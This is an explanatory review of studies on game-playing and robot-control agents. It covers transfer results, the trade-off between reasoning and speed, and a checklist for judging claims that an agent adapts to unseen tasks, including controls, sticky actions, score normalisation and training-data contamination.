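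ARC-AGI-3 games are small, deterministic and turn-based, with a definite goal. ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world. They are also much easier to describe exactly in notes than a fast 3D game.

### Language models in control of a robot

Controlling a robot tests whether this ability extends to continuous movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked through coding tools, so they could write and run programs.

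For each of ten tasks, a model first practises in five different scenes. Its weights stay frozen, so it can retain what it learns only in the files it writes, such as notes and code. It then tries ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout, and starts each one with a fresh copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Performance varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. All the models could walk to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

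The successes at the piano and the abacus combine reasoning with a few well-defined movements. Laundry is soft and changes shape when the robot grips it, which is hard to describe in a note or a short program. The scores alone don't separate what a model learned in its five practice scenes from what it could already do. Scoring the same models without their files would separate the two.

How the model connects to the robot also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The controller supplies movements it learned from robot data, and the language model chooses which to use.

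### Whether practice in one environment helps in others

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, letting them practise in an environment and rewarding success. If the resulting skills carried over, practice in enough environments could prepare a model for new ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with two small models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

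They used five environments that communicate in text: a web shop, question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and BabyAI's grid world. They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment and then tested it in the other four without further training. The table shows the changes for the larger model, in percentage points:

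| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | Web shop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | Web shop, −18.3 |

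On average, training raised the larger model's scores by 41 points in the environment it was trained in but by only 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 3.3 points in the others. Transfer was positive in 15 of the larger model's 20 pairs of training and test environments.

Training in SearchQA may have helped in the web shop because both reward short, precise queries. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, whereas the one trained in SearchQA searched for the key details. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that a model trained there came to depend on this list. That may explain why the model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% in the web shop, which doesn't provide one.

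Training in one environment after another worked better. A model trained first in the web shop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% of a model trained only there, and its performance in the web shop barely dropped. Training in all five environments in sequence gave results comparable to training on a mixture. So one network can learn several environments, but training in one does little to improve its performance in another it hasn't trained in.

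The study shows that a model can pick up habits from the interface of its training environment, and that these habits can hurt its performance in a new environment more than the training helps. The models were small ones from 2024, each trained in only one or two environments before the transfer tests, so the study doesn't show what happens when a much larger model trains in hundreds.

### Knowledge and memory against speed and precision

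Gato lacked several things that help these newer models. It trained on some text but couldn't follow a written explanation of a new game's controls, which Game-TARS learned to do. Its context window was also too short to hold a useful record of what it had tried. Game-TARS keeps recent screens in full but only its written thoughts from earlier steps, so it can retain an outline of more than 2,000 steps. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model can gain 30 points or more by keeping a better record of this kind.

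Written knowledge helps most in games that resemble something people have described. A model trained on text about Pokémon, for example, starts the game with information about what a gym is. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of this advantage, so the high scores on it depend more on experimenting, reasoning and remembering.

Reasoning takes time, however, and it doesn't help in every game. *Game-TARS* compares an agent that never writes out its thoughts, one that does so at every step, and one trained to do so only at important moments:

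| Thinking | Minecraft, success | Doom, reward | Race, time to checkpoint | 2048, points | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| Every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| Important moments | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

Constant thinking more than doubled the score in 2048, a puzzle with no time limit, but nearly halved it in Doom, partly because the agent's reasoning sometimes led it to treat its goal as already reached and stop acting. The researchers paused the browser games while the agent computed, so thinking used no game time in Race, though it would have put the agent at a disadvantage if the game had kept running.

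Most of the results on unfamiliar games share the limitation that the game waits for the model to act. NitroGen's test program freezes the game between decisions, and ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move. Players in Game-TARS's recordings act every 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a large language model that reasons before each action. *Robot-Use Agents* identifies the same problem in robots, where slow reasoning and internet connections cause long delays between commands.

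Precise movement is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months after a year without measurable progress. But robots are still slow, and Playground counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

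## Checking a claim that an agent adapts to unseen tasks

Researchers report adaptation to unseen tasks for most of the agents described so far, but their tests differ greatly. A reader can compare the claims by checking five things in order:

1. What was new about the task?
2. What did the agent receive from it, including results that the researchers used to choose settings?
3. Did any weights or output layers change?
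4. Which controls did the researchers run?
5. What do 0% and 100% mean on the scale?

The order matters because no control can correct for testing on the wrong task. If only the random seed was new, even a perfect score is no evidence of how the agent would perform on new games.

### What was new

Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its rules: which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. They use "task" more narrowly, to mean an environment plus a goal, constraints, a starting position and a test of success. In Breakout, changing the starting wall therefore creates a new task in the same environment, while reversing the joystick creates a new environment.

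Two sets of rules count as different only if an agent could notice. They measure this with

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

where $z_{1:H}$ is a record of $H$ steps of observations, actions and feedback, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The supremum selects the policy in $\Pi$ that best exposes the difference. Rewriting Breakout's code without changing the game gives a distance of zero. So does the variant in which the ball ploughs through bricks, if $H$ is too small for the ball to reach the wall.

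This distance is hard to compute for real games, and a large value doesn't prove that a task requires adaptation. Changing gravity by 10% makes a new environment by this definition, but a robot's old way of walking may still work. It therefore also helps to test how well a policy from the most similar training task does on the new task without adaptation.

### What the agent received and what changed

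Researchers can also help an agent by using the test games to choose settings, which is less obvious than giving it demonstrations, practice or written rules. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues tried four weights for the conservative penalty during fine-tuning and kept the one that worked best. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their contrastive baselines from snapshots taken every 50,000 pretraining steps, up to a million, and reported the best result. That choice favours the baselines, so it can't explain why the Decision Transformer beat them. It would be cleaner to choose settings on a separate group of held-out games.

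The third check is whether the agent was fine-tuned or adapted with its weights frozen. Papers don't always use the terms consistently. For example, Polubarov and colleagues describe Vintix II's cold start as "zero-shot evaluation", but the model's context fills with experience from earlier episodes, so the cold start is a test of in-context adaptation by the definitions used here.

An agent with frozen weights can still need preparation for a new task. Sridhar and colleagues assume that the new task's observation and action formats are known in advance. If researchers have to add an encoder or output layer, they should say whether they trained it and on what data.

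### Controls for other explanations

The basic control for pretraining is to train the same network from scratch on the new task's data. Cheng and colleagues ran this control for JOWA, but Lee and colleagues didn't run it for their Decision Transformer. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues later trained a Decision Transformer from scratch and reported that their pretrained Q-learning agent beat it. But the two agents also learn differently, so isolating the benefit of pretraining would require comparing the Decision Transformer trained from scratch with the pretrained one.

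If the agent receives demonstrations, the next control is a program that copies them, like the one Sridhar and colleagues compared with REGENT, because only the agent's lead over that program can come from pretraining.

For agents with frozen weights, changing the context can reveal whether they use it:

| Change | Expected result if the agent adapts | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
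| Empty the context | Lower score | No change: one fixed policy may suit the task |
| Use experience from the wrong task | Lower score, possibly below that with an empty context | No change: the agent may ignore its context |
| Use a demonstration from another level | Some benefit remains | No benefit: the agent may only copy a route |
| Compare the first episode with later ones | Later scores are higher | No change: the agent may already know the task, or fail to learn it |
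| Clear the context after the last episode | The score returns to its starting level | No change: the agent didn't need its earlier experience |

Few studies run the wrong-task test, but it can show whether a model relies on its context. Yan and colleagues' small world models made worse predictions with experience from the wrong rules than with no experience at all, which showed that they relied on their context.

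Comparing scores between episodes can reveal adaptation only if the agent has room to improve. On training tasks in four of Vintix II's ten domains, the agent is already close to the demonstrator's level in its first episode. A score may also rise because the agent was trained mostly on long contexts and plays badly when its context is nearly empty. Starting the agent with a full context from another task would distinguish this from adaptation.

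### Sticky actions and memorised games

In DQN's recordings, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one, a feature called sticky actions. If a memorised run needs 20 button changes at exact moments, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. If the chance of a repeat is only 5%, the run's chance rises to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so such a low setting is a weak defence against replay.

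Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues turned sticky actions off for testing, as Lee and colleagues had, so neither team's headline scores show how well the agents cope with the randomness that sticky actions add. The later team wanted to compare its results with those of the earlier model, which it considered too expensive to retrain. Retraining shouldn't have been necessary, since Lee and colleagues had released their trained models and anyone could test those with sticky actions.

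Sridhar and colleagues tested with sticky actions, although their demonstrations contain none. They set the sticky-action probability to 20% in new Procgen games and 10% on new levels of familiar ones. For new Atari games, their paper gives 5% when describing the test and 20% when discussing the results.

Sticky actions only stop an agent from replaying moves without using the screen. A program that finds the recorded screen most like the current one at every step can recover from a repeated action, so researchers still need the copying control.

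### Goals that moved between episodes

A test can also undermine adaptation by accident. Meta-World's ML1 protocol measures whether an agent can adapt to a new goal position within one task, such as a new place to put an object. The goal has to stay in the same place across episodes, or what the agent learned about the goal's position in one episode will be wrong in the next.

Polubarov and colleagues report that the goals moved in the recordings and tests for both the first Vintix and REGENT, which had inherited the setup from JAT. They fixed each goal for Vintix II, so their agent saw far fewer goal positions in training, which they consider a harder setting.

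The error doesn't invalidate every Meta-World score from the earlier work. Handling many goal positions is a useful skill, and demonstrations with varied goals can teach it. But the earlier scores don't measure whether the agent remembers a goal from one episode to the next, and they aren't directly comparable with Vintix II's.

### One agent on two scales

The fifth check can change the impression completely. The 70-million-parameter JOWA scores 387.4 points in Gravitar after fine-tuning, where random play earns 173 and DQN 473, according to *MHWA*. On the DQN scale, this is

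$$\frac{387.4 - 173}{473 - 173} = 71\%$$

The standard human score is 3,351.4, so on the human scale the same result is

$$\frac{387.4 - 173}{3{,}351.4 - 173} = 7\%$$

DQN itself reaches only 9% of the human level in Gravitar. The agent comes fairly close to a poor player.

In Robotank, the effect is the opposite:

| Game | JOWA, 70 million | DQN | Human | DQN scale | Human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
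| Gravitar | 387.4 | 473.0 | 3,351.4 | 71% | 7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 908.0 | 3,085.6 | 6,951.6 | 22% | 9% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 19.5 | 14.6 | 88% | 100% |
| Robotank | 13.8 | 63.9 | 11.9 | 19% | 120% |
| Yars' Revenge | 16,339.2 | 18,089.9 | 54,576.9 | 88% | 26% |

Across the five games, the interquartile mean is 60% on the DQN scale and 45% on the human scale, while the median is 71% on the DQN scale and 26% on the human scale. The DQN scale is useful for measuring how much of the recorded player's skill the agent acquired, while the human scale gives a better idea of how well it plays.

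Scores relative to an expert also depend on how good the expert is. Polubarov and colleagues used better Meta-World demonstrators than those used to calculate JAT's and REGENT's scores. If random play has a return of 0, an agent with a return of 900 scores 90% against a demonstrator with a return of 1,000, but 75% against one with a return of 1,200.

### Why 126% became 111.8%

The choice of games also affects the average. Lee and colleagues report that their 200-million-parameter Decision Transformer reached 126% of the human level on 41 games. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues report 111.8% for the same model on 40 games. Both papers give the same raw scores for those 40 games, and the second leaves out only Road Runner.

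Road Runner affects the result indirectly. With 41 games, the interquartile mean discards the ten lowest and ten highest scores and averages the other 21. Road Runner is among the ten highest, so its score isn't averaged. But removing Road Runner moves Assault, which has the highest score of the 21 (416%), into the discarded group, and the average of the remaining 20 is about 112%.

The same agent scored 14 percentage points lower on a different set of games, so a comparison between agents has to use exactly the same games. Raw scores for each game let readers check the comparison. The result also depends on how repeated runs are combined. *MHWA* reports 88.4% when it pools three runs before taking the interquartile mean, and 86.7% when it takes each run's interquartile mean and averages them.

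### Results from a single training run

The result of a training run depends partly on chance, for example on the initial weights and the order of the data. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues ran their main experiments with only one random seed because of the cost. Testing a trained network for more episodes gives a better estimate of how well that network plays, but doesn't show how well a network from another run would play.

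Scores in individual games can vary greatly between retrained copies of the same model. *MHWA*'s three retrained copies of the 70-million-parameter JOWA scored 3,244, 1,294 and 690 points in Carnival, or 85%, 34% and 18% of the human level. In Atlantis, their scores ranged from about 126,000 to 3.2 million points. Their interquartile means over 14 games were much closer, at 56.5%, 52.8% and 49.5%.

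Tests on new games usually include fewer games, so such differences are less likely to cancel out. With five games, the interquartile mean averages only three scores. Researchers should also repeat the pretraining where possible, because repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't measure how much results vary between pretraining runs.

Running more seeds doesn't make up for a narrow choice of games. The confidence intervals in *MHWA* describe variation between training runs on a fixed set of games, so they don't indicate how well the agent would do on a different set.

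### Models that may have read the guide

For Gato or JOWA, researchers can list the training tasks and check that a game isn't among them. This check is much harder for a model trained on web data, because the data may include a guide to the game, videos of it or its source code, even if the model never played it.

Using a guide is a useful ability, and often the one a user wants, but it doesn't show that an agent can discover the rules or goal of an unseen task. An agent that already knows how to win may improve in its first few episodes only because it is learning the controls.

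New, unpublished games are the best protection against overlap with the training data. Once games are public, solutions can end up in the training data of later models, so a test needs to keep its games private or replace them regularly.

For an existing game, researchers could prompt the model to explain the rules and a winning strategy before showing it the screen. A good answer shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but a bad one is weaker evidence that it lacks this knowledge, because a model may recognise a situation that it can't describe.

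Another option is to change the rules so that published advice becomes wrong. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the power pellets could make the ghosts faster instead of vulnerable. A model that relies on that advice should start badly but recover if it can learn from experience. The altered game may be harder for everyone, so the test needs a comparison with people or with agents trained from scratch.

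### Return after K steps of adaptation

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent by a state $M_t$, which can include its memory and its weights, and a learning rule $L$ that updates this state from experience. Their notation makes it possible to write down what a test of adaptation should measure:

$$J_K = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[R_E(\pi(\cdot \mid M_K))\big], \qquad M_{t+1} = L(M_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, y_t)$$

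Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is a distribution of environments that the agent didn't train on, and $R_E$ is the average return in environment $E$, normalised so that returns are comparable across games. The agent takes action $a_t$ and receives the observation $o_{t+1}$ and feedback $y_t$. It has $K$ steps to adapt before the scored episodes begin.

The formula covers all three ways an agent can handle a new task. With $K = 0$, it measures zero-shot performance. In-context adaptation changes the memory in $M$, and fine-tuning changes the weights. If the experience comes from recordings, $K$ counts recorded steps.

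A high $J_K$ doesn't by itself show adaptation. Suppose one agent scores 60% at the start and 62% after 5,000 steps, while another goes from 10% to 55%. The first agent is better at the new games, but the second adapted much more. A report should give both $J_K$ and the gain $J_K - J_0$, ideally for several values of $K$. $J_K$ also excludes points lost while the agent learns, which matters if mistakes do harm. RL-squared's training objective includes them.

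Several published tests approximate parts of this target:

| Test | What $K$ counts | Main difference from the target |
|---|---|---|
| JOWA and MHWA, fine-tuned | 5,000 steps recorded by DQN | The agent doesn't gather its own experience, and there are only five new games |
| Scaled Q-learning, online | 3 million frames of the agent's own play | The three scored games are variants of training games |
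| REGENT | Steps in expert demonstrations | Someone must already play the new game well |
| Vintix II, cold start | The agent's own steps | Most held-out tasks are close to training tasks, and there are no learning curves for them |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The agent's own actions | It scores how efficiently the agent completes levels, not its return after a fixed number of steps |

A direct test of adaptation would let an agent play unpublished games for a fixed number of steps, without instructions or demonstrations, then measure its return with and without that experience. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest in its task, since the agent starts without instructions or demonstrations. JOWA's test is closer in procedure because it fixes the amount of data and measures the return afterwards.
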